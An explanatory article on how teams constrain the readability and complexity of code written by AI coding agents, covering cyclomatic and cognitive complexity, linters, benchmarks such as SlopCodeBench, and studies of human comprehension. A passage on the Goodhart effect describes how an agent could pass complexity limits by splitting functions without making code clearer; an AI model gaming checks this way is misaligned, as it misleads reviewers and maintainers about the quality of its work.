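# Readability, complexity and style constraints on AI-generated code

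## Why and how people constrain code that AI writes

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and continues until a programming task is done. People read the code it writes. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) cites research from before coding agents which found that professional developers spend more than half their working time understanding programs. Software teams have therefore long limited how complex a piece of code may become, banned constructions that easily lead to mistakes, and required a fixed layout. Many teams now apply such rules to agents, mainly because agents write code faster than people can read it.

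### Volume and review

Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and that the number comes from internal records no outside party has verified. Anthropic also sells Claude. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the results. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

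AI agents have increased the amount of code firms write more than the amount of software they finish. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or never. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests (sets of changes submitted for colleagues to review) rose by 23%. Completed work items barely increased, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These results assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike, which no one can check directly.

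Reviewers' own accounts fit this picture. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 specialists in the United States and Europe for its 2026 report on code review. According to Inc. Russia, 82% said that staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand, yet only 26% were confident that they understood it as well as code from a human author. A further finding is more worrying for anyone who relies on those manual checks: 58% grasp the general intent of the code without working through all the details. These are opinions about one's own understanding, and nobody tested the respondents. Inside Anthropic the shortage has shifted to human attention generally. Agents there spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person's input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

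*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review cannot keep up with the code agents produce, so the queue grows until time pressure turns review into a formality. The paper proposes that an independent agent review the code instead of a person, and that people step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a risk threshold. Agents could also write explanations and architectural summaries on demand.

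The diagnosis agrees with what Chen and Stratton measured. The remedy still leaves people to read the doubtful and risky changes, where misreading does the most harm. It also depends on the reviewing agent being independent in practice. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their companies have agents check code that the same systems wrote, and an agent that made a logical error while writing may miss it again while reviewing.

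Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told an interviewer that the percentage of code written by AI is no longer a meaningful measure. He pointed instead to the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its internal coding agent, when code submissions rose by 30% and the number of changes that engineers had to reverse fell by a third, as reported in Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. Four weeks is a short period, and although a low rate of reversals shows that the code works for now, it doesn't show whether an engineer who has to change the code next year will be able to follow it.

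Constraints on AI-written code exist for the people who have to work with it or answer for it. A reviewer has to understand a change well enough to notice a mistake. Whoever repairs the program later may have only the code to go on, since the agent's session has ended and no colleague remembers writing it. A firm that uses the program for payroll or patient records is responsible for the outcome, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

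### Readability and comprehension

Readability is how easy people judge a piece of code to be to read. Comprehension is whether, and how fast, people work out what the code does. Researchers measure comprehension by asking participants to answer questions about a program, fill in missing parts, extend it or find a bug, then recording whether they succeed and often how long they take. Some studies add eye tracking or brain scans. Muñoz Barón and colleagues treat readability and understandability as separate but closely related, and warn that the field has no standard usage, with some papers merging the two by defining readability as the effort needed to understand code. They also separate people's ratings of how understandable code is from their performance on tasks, because different factors may affect each.

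The gap is easy to see in a short function, a function being a named block of code that does one job. This one is in the programming language Python:

```python
def advance(pattern):
    lowest = pattern & -pattern
    raised = pattern + lowest
    return raised | (((pattern ^ raised) >> 2) // lowest)
```

The function has four short lines, even spacing and ordinary English words for names. It finds the next larger whole number whose binary form contains the same number of 1s, so given 3 (11 in binary) it returns 5 (101), given 5 it returns 6 (110), and given 6 it returns 9 (1001). Programmers know the trick as Gosper's hack, after the mathematician Bill Gosper, and one who has never seen it may well need pencil and paper to work it out. A better name or a comment would explain what the function is for, but not why it works. A reviewer who glances at the layout could rate the code highly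 without knowing whether it contains a mistake.

### Two complexity scores

Teams can't run an experiment on every change, so they use scores computed automatically from the code. The two most common are based on control flow, which is the order in which a program runs its steps and where that order can branch or repeat.

Thomas McCabe devised cyclomatic complexity when some firms limited the length of program modules, for instance to 50 lines. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, objected that 50 lines can hold 25 consecutive "if" statements, and that such a program could have as many as 33.5 million (2^25) distinct paths, because each "if" doubles the number. Counting every path is impractical, and a loop can make the number infinite, so McCabe counted independent paths, a smallest set that can be combined to produce all the others. If the code is drawn as a chart in which each box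 is a run of steps without branches and each arrow is a possible move to another box, a single function with *e* arrows and *n* boxes has a cyclomatic complexity of *e* − *n* + 2. McCabe also proved that this equals the number of decision points plus one, which is how people compute it in practice. A condition that joins two tests with "and" counts as two decisions.

SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking software, introduced the cognitive complexity score in 2017 to reflect how hard control flow is to follow. Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* gives the company's three rules. Code gets one point for each break in its top-to-bottom flow, such as a loop or a condition. A break inside another gets an extra point for each level of nesting. Shorthand that readably condenses several lines into one adds no points.

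Two small functions in JavaScript show where the scores part. The function `countLate` goes through a list of orders and counts the late ones:

```javascript
function countLate(orders) {
  let late = 0;
  for (const order of orders) {
    if (order.isLate) {
      late = late + 1;
    }
  }
  return late;
}
```

The function `shippingLabel` turns a numeric code into a word. Its "switch" picks one of several listed alternatives, and "default" covers every value that the list leaves out:

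```javascript
function shippingLabel(code) {
  switch (code) {
    case 1: return "standard";
    case 2: return "express";
    default: return "unknown";
  }
}
```

| Part of the code | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| `countLate`: the function itself | 1 | 0 |
| `countLate`: the loop (`for`) | 1 | 1 |
| `countLate`: the `if`, one level deep in the loop | 1 | 2 |
| **`countLate`: total** | **3** | **3** |
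| `shippingLabel`: the function itself | 1 | 0 |
| `shippingLabel`: the `switch` with two cases and a default | 2 | 1 |
| **`shippingLabel`: total** | **3** | **1** |

McCabe's chart method gives the same cyclomatic complexity. For `countLate`, the boxes are the opening step, the loop's test, the "if" test, the addition and the return. Six arrows connect these five boxes, and 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. For `shippingLabel`, the boxes are the switch, its three alternatives and the exit, also connected by six arrows, so the result is again 3. *Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996) sets the number of tests a function requires equal to its cyclomatic complexity. For `countLate`, three tests would be enough: an empty list, a list with a punctual order and a list with a late one.

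Most readers would find `shippingLabel` easier, and cognitive complexity reflects that because it adds one point for the whole switch, however many cases the switch has. McCabe himself set an upper limit of 10 for each module, which he called reasonable but not magical, and exempted long lists of independent cases because the limit seemed unreasonable there. Nesting has the opposite effect and can make cognitive complexity the higher of the two scores. Campbell's example is a function that adds up prime numbers, with a loop inside a loop, a condition inside both, and a jump from there back to the outer loop. Its cyclomatic complexity is 4, but its cognitive complexity is 7, with 1 point for the outer loop, 2 for the inner loop, 3 for the condition and 1 for the jump.

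Published counts of cyclomatic complexity sometimes differ, which matters when copying a limit from one tool to another. McCabe counted a switch as one decision fewer than its number of alternatives, so two cases and a default make two decisions and a score of 3. Campbell gives a switch of the same shape a 4 because SonarSource also counts the default, and Sonar's *Metrics definition* lists the same practice for its C and C++ checker. Muñoz Barón and colleagues compare a loop and a switch much like the pair above and give the loop a 2, one less than McCabe's count.

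Neither cyclomatic nor cognitive complexity measures everything that makes code hard to understand. `advance` uses Gosper's trick, which has no branches, so it gets a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a cognitive complexity of 0, the lowest possible values, though it is hard to follow. On ordinary code, Muñoz Barón and colleagues found that people tended to need more time for code with higher cognitive complexity and to rate it as harder, but results for correct answers were mixed.

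### The tools and where constraints act

A linter is a program that examines source code without running it and reports violations of style, complexity or safety rules. Biome, a linter for JavaScript and related languages, has a rule that limits a function's cognitive complexity to 15 by default. The rule's documentation, *noExcessiveCognitiveComplexity*, shows a function with three nested loops, two nested conditions inside those, and a choice between two outputs inside the conditions. The levels add 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 points, so Biome prints a message with the score, the limit and a request to restructure the function. The same function has a cyclomatic complexity of 7 and would pass McCabe's limit of 10. Biome leaves the rule off by default, and when a team turns it on, Biome reports violations as information unless the team raises their severity to error.

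A formatter changes the layout of code, meaning its spaces, indentation and line breaks, without changing what the program does. It can make code look better, but it cannot lower cyclomatic complexity, which Watson and McCabe describe as completely independent of text formatting. A type checker verifies, before a program runs, that the code uses values according to their declared types. If a function expects a number and another part of the program passes it a name, the type checker reports the mismatch, which might otherwise go unnoticed until a customer encounters the error.

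Continuous integration is a service that runs such tools automatically. When someone proposes a change, it builds the program on a separate machine, runs the tests and checkers, and reports whether everything passed. It is useful because the checks run on every change, so people don't have to remember to run them and can't quietly skip them.

With these tools a team, or the company that makes the model, can constrain an agent's code at five places:

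1. Instructions: the team writes its rules into the agent's task, or into a file that the agent reads before each task, and relies on the model to follow them.
2. Restriction during generation: the model writes text in small fragments, and software attached to it rules out, at every step, any next fragment that would break a formal rule such as the grammar of the language.
3. Feedback during the work: the agent runs the linter, the type checker and the tests, reads their reports, and revises the code until the complaints stop.
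4. The merge gate: an automatic check, usually part of continuous integration, keeps a change out of the shared code until it passes, whether a person or an agent wrote it.
5. Training: the model's developer rewards clearer code while the model is still learning, so that the habit carries over to later tasks without instructions.

At several of these places, the code's author works toward the score, and a score can stop tracking what it was meant to measure once something optimizes it. This is the Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. SonarSource expected human programmers to try to improve their scores. Campbell writes that the company designed the metric knowing that "if we measure it, you will try to improve it", so it tried to award points only for constructions that really take extra effort to understand.

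That design is less reliable when an agent revises its code until the linter reports nothing. For example, moving the two conditions and the final choice in Biome's 21-point function into a separate function leaves 6 points (1 + 2 + 3) in the loops. The new function also has 6, because its nesting is counted from zero. Both functions pass easily, and the program does exactly what it did before. The split helps readers if the new function has a good name and makes sense by itself. Otherwise, they have to look in two places and the code is harder to follow than before.

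## Measuring what coding agents write without constraints

To tell whether a complexity limit or style rule changes anything, a team needs a baseline before setting the rule. It has to score the code its agent writes without the rule and compare the scores with a reference, usually code that people wrote. In some published baselines, agents' code is far more tangled than human code and gets worse with each change, while in others there is hardly any difference. Much of this disagreement is due to differences in how long the agent works on one program and how much people edit the result.

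### SlopCodeBench

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build programs in stages, with each agent extending its own earlier code. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At a problem's first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the code it has written so far, but no record of its earlier conversation. One problem asks for a program that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designs its first version around Python has a lot to rewrite later.

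The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent decides how to organize the code. The agent never sees the tests or its quality scores, so it can't tailor its code to the scores. The basic prompt asks only for a program that meets the specification and a list of the packages it needs.

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models on the Python version of the benchmark. No agent got through a whole problem without failing a test. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint.

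They also gave the code two quality scores. Verbosity is the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines in the program. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions:

- mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of source code)
- erosion = mass of all functions with a complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

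The square root limits the effect of length, so a function four times as long counts only twice as much. In a program with one function of complexity 24 and 100 lines, and three functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines each, the large function has a mass of 24 × √100 = 240. The small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 60 together. The total mass is 300, so the erosion is 240 ÷ 300 = 0.8.

An agent can game this score by splitting functions, just as it can game Biome's limit. If it spread the large function's 23 decision points over three functions of complexity 9, 9 and 8, erosion would drop from 0.8 to 0. The agents in the benchmark had no reason to do this because they didn't know about the score.

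Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the start and the end of a problem, the average number of functions with a complexity of 10 or more rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of the worst function rose from 27.5 to 69. In one program by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python module to read command-line options. The last version read seven options by hand, each with two nearly identical branches, such as one for "--role admin" and one for "--role=admin". The agent never moved the repeated steps into a shared function. Such copying explains most of the growth in verbosity, since duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

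For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share of histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

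Human code also gets worse, but more slowly and from a better starting point. The rates per step are the weakest part of the comparison, because a checkpoint adds a substantial feature, while the step from one sampled commit to the next could be a small fix or a year of work. The gap in average scores is stronger evidence. Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average for agents, and hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks) had about the same erosion, 0.33, as the rest. But many of these projects are far larger than anything the agents wrote, which may explain some of the gap in erosion, since a single big function can hold most of the mass in a small program.

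Better instructions helped, up to a point. One alternative prompt, called "anti-slop", told agents to avoid giant functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar habits. Averaged over whole runs, it had these effects:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with a perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
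| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The prompt reduced erosion by 34.3% to 57.6% and verbosity by 27.5% to 35.6%, depending on the model. (The paper's abstract gives reductions of up to a third, which is too low for erosion.) Code from GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 ended up with less erosion than the average human repository. But the code kept getting worse at about the same rate, 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average. Only GPT 5.4's code improved between start and finish. A second prompt, which told agents to plan before coding, also lowered both scores, but by less. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and fewer checkpoints had a perfect result. Neither prompt gave agents a complexity report, though such feedback can also lower erosion.

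Erosion hardly matters to the agent itself, according to the paper's appendix. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with passing the next (−0.018) and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted cost much better (0.502). The case against eroded code therefore depends mostly on its effect on the people who have to read it. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test any readers, and how well complexity scores track human understanding is a separate question.

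### Comparisons with human-written code

Other evidence is more favorable to AI. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks, with results varying by study.

Some of the best results for AI come from short, self-contained tasks. Dantas and Maia (2026), in *Code readability assessment and improvement*, took 327 Java programming questions and compared answers from Stack Overflow with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They ran all 1,635 snippets through the linter SonarLint and counted warnings from 77 rules that they had classed as concerning readability. The models' code frequently had fewer such warnings than the human code. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) reports a similar result for Python exercises, where the models' solutions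 had fewer bugs and needed less effort to fix. However, Stack Overflow answers are quick illustrations that their authors may not have meant for working products, and linter warnings don't measure whether people understand the code.

For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and developed it further without AI, to test whether AI-assisted code is harder to work with. The researchers found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between participants who inherited AI-assisted code and those who inherited code written without AI. They measured quality with CodeHealth, a score sold by CodeScene, where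 Borg works, but completion time doesn't depend on that score.

This is the most direct evidence available on whether other people can work with the code, but it has two important limits. The lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a small one. The experiment also took place in late 2024, when a developer with an assistant still steered most of the work, so a person had already worked on the AI-assisted code before anyone else had to.

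*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-written code on GitHub with human code of similar length from the same repository, written before the project's first sign of AI use. It identifies the AI code through comments in which developers said that an AI tool had written it. Across 77 measures, including cyclomatic complexity and nesting, the differences were mostly small or absent. AI code had more comments and less duplication (14.3% of lines against 27.6%), and a security scanner raised fewer alerts per thousand lines (10.0 against 13.6).

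Developers returned to work on the AI-assisted changes more often over 30 and 90 days, and the code took longer to stabilize, though a minority of changes accounted for most of these effects. Some evidence suggests that agents' code fails outright less often than human code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reversed commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 32% less often than human commits. Like Google's reversal rate, this shows only that the code works for now.

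### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) paired 806 GitHub repositories that had added a configuration file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar repositories that hadn't. They compared how the two groups changed over the same months, much as Chen and Stratton did with firms.

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Increases in static analysis warnings and total cognitive complexity lasted, averaging 30.3% and 41.6%. Part of both increases came from growth, because larger programs have more warnings and more total complexity. When He and colleagues controlled more strictly for code size, the increase in warnings was no longer significant, but complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable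 projects. The 9% is the better estimate of how much more complex the code was for its size, though maintainers faced an increase closer to the full 41.6%.

He and colleagues also estimated that a doubling of complexity cuts the lines a project adds later by 64.5%. Complexity would have to triple to cancel out the whole speed gain, so they suspect that many developers also got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The configuration file shows only that someone in the project set the tool up. Warnings and complexity increased more in repositories with signs of heavier use. The agents of 2024 and 2025 were also weaker than today's.

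### Why short tasks and long runs disagree

Code erodes through repeated changes, so the erosion doesn't appear in a single short task. Claude Opus 4.7's main function had a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint, only a little over McCabe's limit, but reached 92 because the agent kept adding options to it. Borg and colleagues' experiment involved one feature and one handover, which is probably too few steps for this growth to appear. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) argues more generally that most studies measure code at one moment and miss the technical debt (extra work created by earlier shortcuts) that builds up across versions.

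People also filter what gets into real projects. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers review AI-generated code, ask for changes and fit it to the surrounding code, which would explain why the team found smaller differences than laboratory studies did. The agents in SlopCodeBench worked without a reviewer.

The choice of comparison also affects the results. Mao et al. looked for human code within 20% of the length of each AI sample. This is sensible for comparing style, but it can hide the main problem in long runs, which is that functions get too long. If an agent writes one 240-line function where a person would have written six 40-line functions, comparing it with a 240-line human function removes the difference. He et al. measured whole projects, so their measurements included this kind of growth.

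Both findings can therefore be right, for different ways of working. A team whose developers ask for small pieces of code and edit them should expect results close to those of Mao and colleagues. If agents extend their own code for weeks with little review, SlopCodeBench is the better guide, though it is an extreme case because it has no human oversight.

### Taking a baseline

A team can use the same methods on its own code. The team gives the agent its usual model and tools but none of the rules being tested. The agent then makes a series of connected changes to one program, perhaps five to eight, starting each from the code it left after the previous one. Separate small tasks will probably make the agent look better than it is.

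To avoid blaming an agent for old problems, each change needs a score before and after. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran linters and a security scanner on the code immediately before and after each AI-written commit. They matched the warnings in the two lists, allowing for lines that had moved, and counted a warning as new only if it was on a line that the commit had changed. In 302,600 commits from more than 6,000 repositories, the share that introduced at least one problem ranged from 7.5% to 14.8%, depending on the assistant. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still there in the latest version of the code. Most of the problems were code smells, patterns that work but make code harder to maintain. The data cover only AI commits, so they can't show whether people would have done better.

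The team needs its own human-written code as a reference, ideally from the months after the project stopped growing quickly and before the team started using AI, the period Mao and colleagues used. The comparison should include the longest functions and the total complexity, as well as averages for code of equal length. If the team plans to give the agent one of these scores as a target, it should hide at least one other score from the agent from the start.

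## Choosing a measure that predicts human understanding

A complexity limit helps readers only if code with a lower complexity score is easier for people to understand. Researchers have tested this by giving people code to work through and comparing their results with the scores. The common scores predict moderately well how long people need to work through a piece of code, but they predict poorly whether people will understand it correctly. None is accurate enough to guarantee that a function is clear.

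### Cognitive complexity

The broadest test of a single score is a 2020 meta-analysis by Muñoz Barón and colleagues. They combined data from ten experiments in which people had worked with code, covering 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. None of the experiments had dealt with cognitive complexity, so the team calculated the score for every snippet, averaged the participants' results for each one, and measured how closely the scores and results were correlated.

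The table gives the outcome as a correlation coefficient, *r*, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 or −1 when the relationship is perfect. If the score predicts difficulty, *r* should be positive for time, because harder code takes longer. It should be negative for correct answers and for ratings, since a higher rating meant easier code.

| What the experiments recorded | Experiments | Snippets | Combined *r* | Range |
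|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Time and mistakes combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

With an *r* of 0.54, someone who picks two snippets at random and guesses that the one with the higher score takes longer will be right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For most of the data, the team calculated a rank correlation, τ, which compares snippets in pairs, and then converted it to *r*. Reversing the conversion gives τ = (2/π) × arcsin(0.54) ≈ 0.36, and (1 + 0.36) ÷ 2 = 0.68. When the guess is about correct answers instead of time, the same calculation gives only 54%. Both percentages refer to averages over many participants, and a single reader is harder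 to predict.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the gap between time and correctness. People who find a snippet hard can slow down until they are sure of the answer, so the difficulty affects their time but not their mistakes. The cognitive complexity score would then reflect effort, which still matters to a reviewer with a long queue, who may not be able to slow down and may make mistakes instead. Ratings match the score less closely, perhaps because people apply different standards and also react to names and layout, which it ignores. The brain activity result is weak evidence because it comes from 12 snippets in one experiment, with the range covering three areas of the brain.

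There is little evidence about code near 15, the default cognitive complexity limit in SonarSource's tools and Biome. Only two of the ten experiments included any snippet above 15, and in one of those the highest score was 16. In nine of the ten, the median snippet scored 4 or less. Muñoz Barón and colleagues therefore don't recommend a limit and advise keeping the score as low as possible. They call cognitive complexity the first validated score based purely on code. However, they didn't run the same analysis for cyclomatic complexity or the number of lines, so the meta-analysis can't show that cognitive complexity predicts understanding better than either.

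### Other scores, alone and combined

Simone Scalabrino and colleagues ran the largest search for a better score. Fifty students and 13 professional developers read 50 Java functions from ten open-source projects, producing 440 evaluations. Participants said whether they had understood a function, and those who said yes answered three questions about it. The researchers then tested 121 measures, including complexity, length, comment readability and developer experience. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, only one measure correlated with time, at 0.11, and eight correlated with ratings, the strongest at −0.13.

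Combining the measures helped a little. Scalabrino and colleagues trained machine-learning models on them but judged the predictions too inaccurate for practical use. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) repeated the experiment in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* and found that many such models did no better than guessing. Asher Trockman and colleagues reanalyzed Scalabrino's data with different statistics and found a small but significant link between code features and understanding. They thought a useful combined score might be possible with more data.

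The same data show that people's reports of their own understanding can be unreliable. Participants claimed to have understood the function in 304 of the 440 evaluations, but in 89 of those 304 (29%) they then answered at most one of the three questions correctly. A measure that predicts ratings perfectly would still miss this kind of mistake.

Luigi Lavazza and colleagues used regression, which fits a formula to past data, to predict comprehension time from scores such as cyclomatic complexity. Their predictions were off by about 30% on average. That is accurate enough to tell a function that takes two minutes to understand from one that takes twenty, but not to show that a rewrite cut reading time by 10%.

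Norman Peitek and colleagues scanned the brains of 16 students as they worked out the output of 12 short Java programs. The students showed stronger signs of concentration on programs with higher values of Halstead's measures, which count operators and the values they act on, and of DepDegree, which counts how much each step depends on values computed earlier. Higher cyclomatic complexity went with weaker signs of concentration, and the number of lines had the weakest relationship of all. The researchers warned that the sample was small and that they hadn't chosen the programs for this purpose. Still, the result fits a known gap in the complexity scores, which don't capture the difficulty of tracking how each value depends on the last in a function without branches, such as `advance`.

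The choice of measure also depends on what readers have to do with the code. Reviewers need to work out a program's output and explain what it does. In Nadia Kasto and Jacqueline Whalley's analysis of a first-year Java exam, cyclomatic complexity and depth of nesting correlated with how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but not with how well they explained in plain English what it did.

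### The confound with code size

Long functions usually have more branches, and they take longer to read even when nothing in them is difficult, so a complexity score could predict reading time just because it rises with length. The meta-analysis didn't hold length constant, so length may account for some of the 0.54 correlation.

A partial correlation removes the influence of a third factor. With *c* for complexity, *t* for time and *l* for length, the formula is:

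*r*(*c*,*t* without *l*) = (*r*(*c*,*t*) − *r*(*c*,*l*) × *r*(*t*,*l*)) ÷ √((1 − *r*(*c*,*l*)²) × (1 − *r*(*t*,*l*)²))

Suppose, using values invented for illustration, that complexity correlates with length at 0.7 and time correlates with length at 0.6. The numerator of the formula is then 0.54 − 0.42 = 0.12, the denominator is √(0.51 × 0.64) ≈ 0.57, and the result is 0.21. In that case, most of the apparent predictive power would come from length, which any editor can display.

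Large data sets suggest that complexity scores mostly reflect code size. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in which complexity scores carried little information once size was held constant. In a study of Cursor by He and colleagues, most of the rise in complexity disappeared after they controlled for size.

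Controlling for length can hide the overlong functions that agents produce in long runs, so it isn't always right. Length matters more as a confound when a team compares two versions of a function or wants to know whether complexity adds any information beyond line count. The simplest precaution is to report complexity and line count together.

### Pairs, verifier warnings and perplexity

Recent studies have tried to get around the weakness of the usual scores. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro had models compare two snippets and predict which was easier, or whether they were about the same, rather than predict how hard a single snippet is. They used Scalabrino's data and an older set of 100 short Java snippets that 121 students had rated from 1 to 5. Together, the two sets contain about 12,500 human judgments. They tested ten kinds of model, including two large language models, and compared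 each with the better of two trivial strategies, guessing at random and always giving the most common answer.

Models that scored snippets one at a time often failed to beat these strategies, and their best average improvement was 33.4%. Models that compared pairs beat them in 96.8% of the configurations tested, by up to 159.8%. These figures probably overstate the advantage of comparing pairs. On the strictest test of understanding, 48 of Scalabrino's 50 functions fell into the same class, so always predicting that class is right 96% of the time and leaves a model little room to improve. A model can beat a strategy that scores 0.90 out of 1 by at most 11%, but it can more than triple a score of 0.30. De Silva and colleagues chose relative improvement because the raw results of the two tasks aren't comparable, but this measure favors the task whose simple strategies score lower. The results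 for pairs were also less consistent when the models had to predict one developer's judgment instead of the group average.

Even so, teams compare versions when an agent rewrites a function. Most of the 38 practitioners surveyed by De Silva and colleagues saw some use in both kinds of prediction, and they preferred comparing pairs more strongly for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and code review. They also wanted each prediction to come with an explanation and a suggested fix.

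Another attempt used formal verifiers, programs that try to prove code can't make certain errors and issue a warning where the proof fails. Some of these warnings are false alarms, set off by code that is correct but roundabout. For example, a program can check that a position in a list exists before reading it, or it can try to read it anyway and catch the error if it doesn't exist. Both approaches are safe, but many verifiers can't prove that the second is. Kobi Feldman and colleagues found a small correlation (0.23) between the number of false alarms and how hard people found the code.

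De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, tested whether the correlation between verifier warnings and code difficulty helps predict how well people understand code. They trained six types of model on 150 Java snippets, first with 84 ordinary code features and details about the developer, then with the number of warnings added. Adding the warnings improved predictions for 10 to 13 of the 30 combinations of model and human measure, depending on the accuracy metric, and most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Of all the models, 47% did worse than a naive baseline. A measure can correlate with difficulty without improving predictions if the ordinary features already capture the same information.

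Perplexity measures how unexpected a piece of text or code is to a language model. The model assigns each small fragment a probability based on what came before it. If the typical fragment has a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. (Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log *p* over all fragments, where *p* is each fragment's probability.) Youssef Abdelsalam and colleagues found that perplexity was higher at the places in a program where brain recordings showed that readers were confused.

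*Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (Rong, Sefidi Esfahani et al., 2026) tested whether perplexity predicts how hard whole functions are to understand. Perplexity correlated with difficulty at 0.18 on Scalabrino's 50 functions and at 0.26 on 20 Python and JavaScript functions, but neither correlation was statistically significant. The study also compared 171 Java functions before and after developers changed them because a reviewer wanted them to be easier to understand. The earlier version had the higher perplexity in only 47.4% of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

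The team gives several reasons why perplexity can be a poor predictor of how hard code is for people to understand. A rare name or an unusual number can cause a spike in perplexity without confusing anyone, and one spike can dominate the average. Perplexity also depends on the model used to calculate it. On one small set of functions, a DeepSeek model's perplexity correlated with difficulty at −0.64, so code with higher perplexity tended to be easier for people.

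For 25 of Scalabrino's 50 functions, between 40% and 60% of the answers were correct. Whether people understood these functions depended on who was reading. This affects every measure in this section, because a score calculated from the code alone can't reflect differences between readers.

### Readability models and LLM judges

Some researchers have trained models on people's ratings of code to rate new code. The best known is Scalabrino's readability classifier, which combines features such as the readability of comments and how well the parts of a text fit together. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) tested such models on 120 AI-generated Java functions that developers had rated. The functions solved puzzles from Code Golf, a game in which the shortest program wins. The models' scores generally had a fairly low correlation with the developers'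 ratings, but the correlation was moderate for Scalabrino's model. In earlier studies, one person's ratings correlated with the group average at only about 0.5, so a model can't be expected to do much better.

LLM judges, which are language models asked to score code, have so far predicted human readability ratings poorly, even though they can consider whether a name fits what a variable holds, which no complexity score does. Kadam's review cites a benchmark called CoReEval, on which LLM judges' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. The Java correlation is lower than the 0.31 of Scalabrino's classifier, which needs no language model. The Python correlation is practically zero, so a team that uses Python can't rely on a judge just because it gave sensible results for Java.

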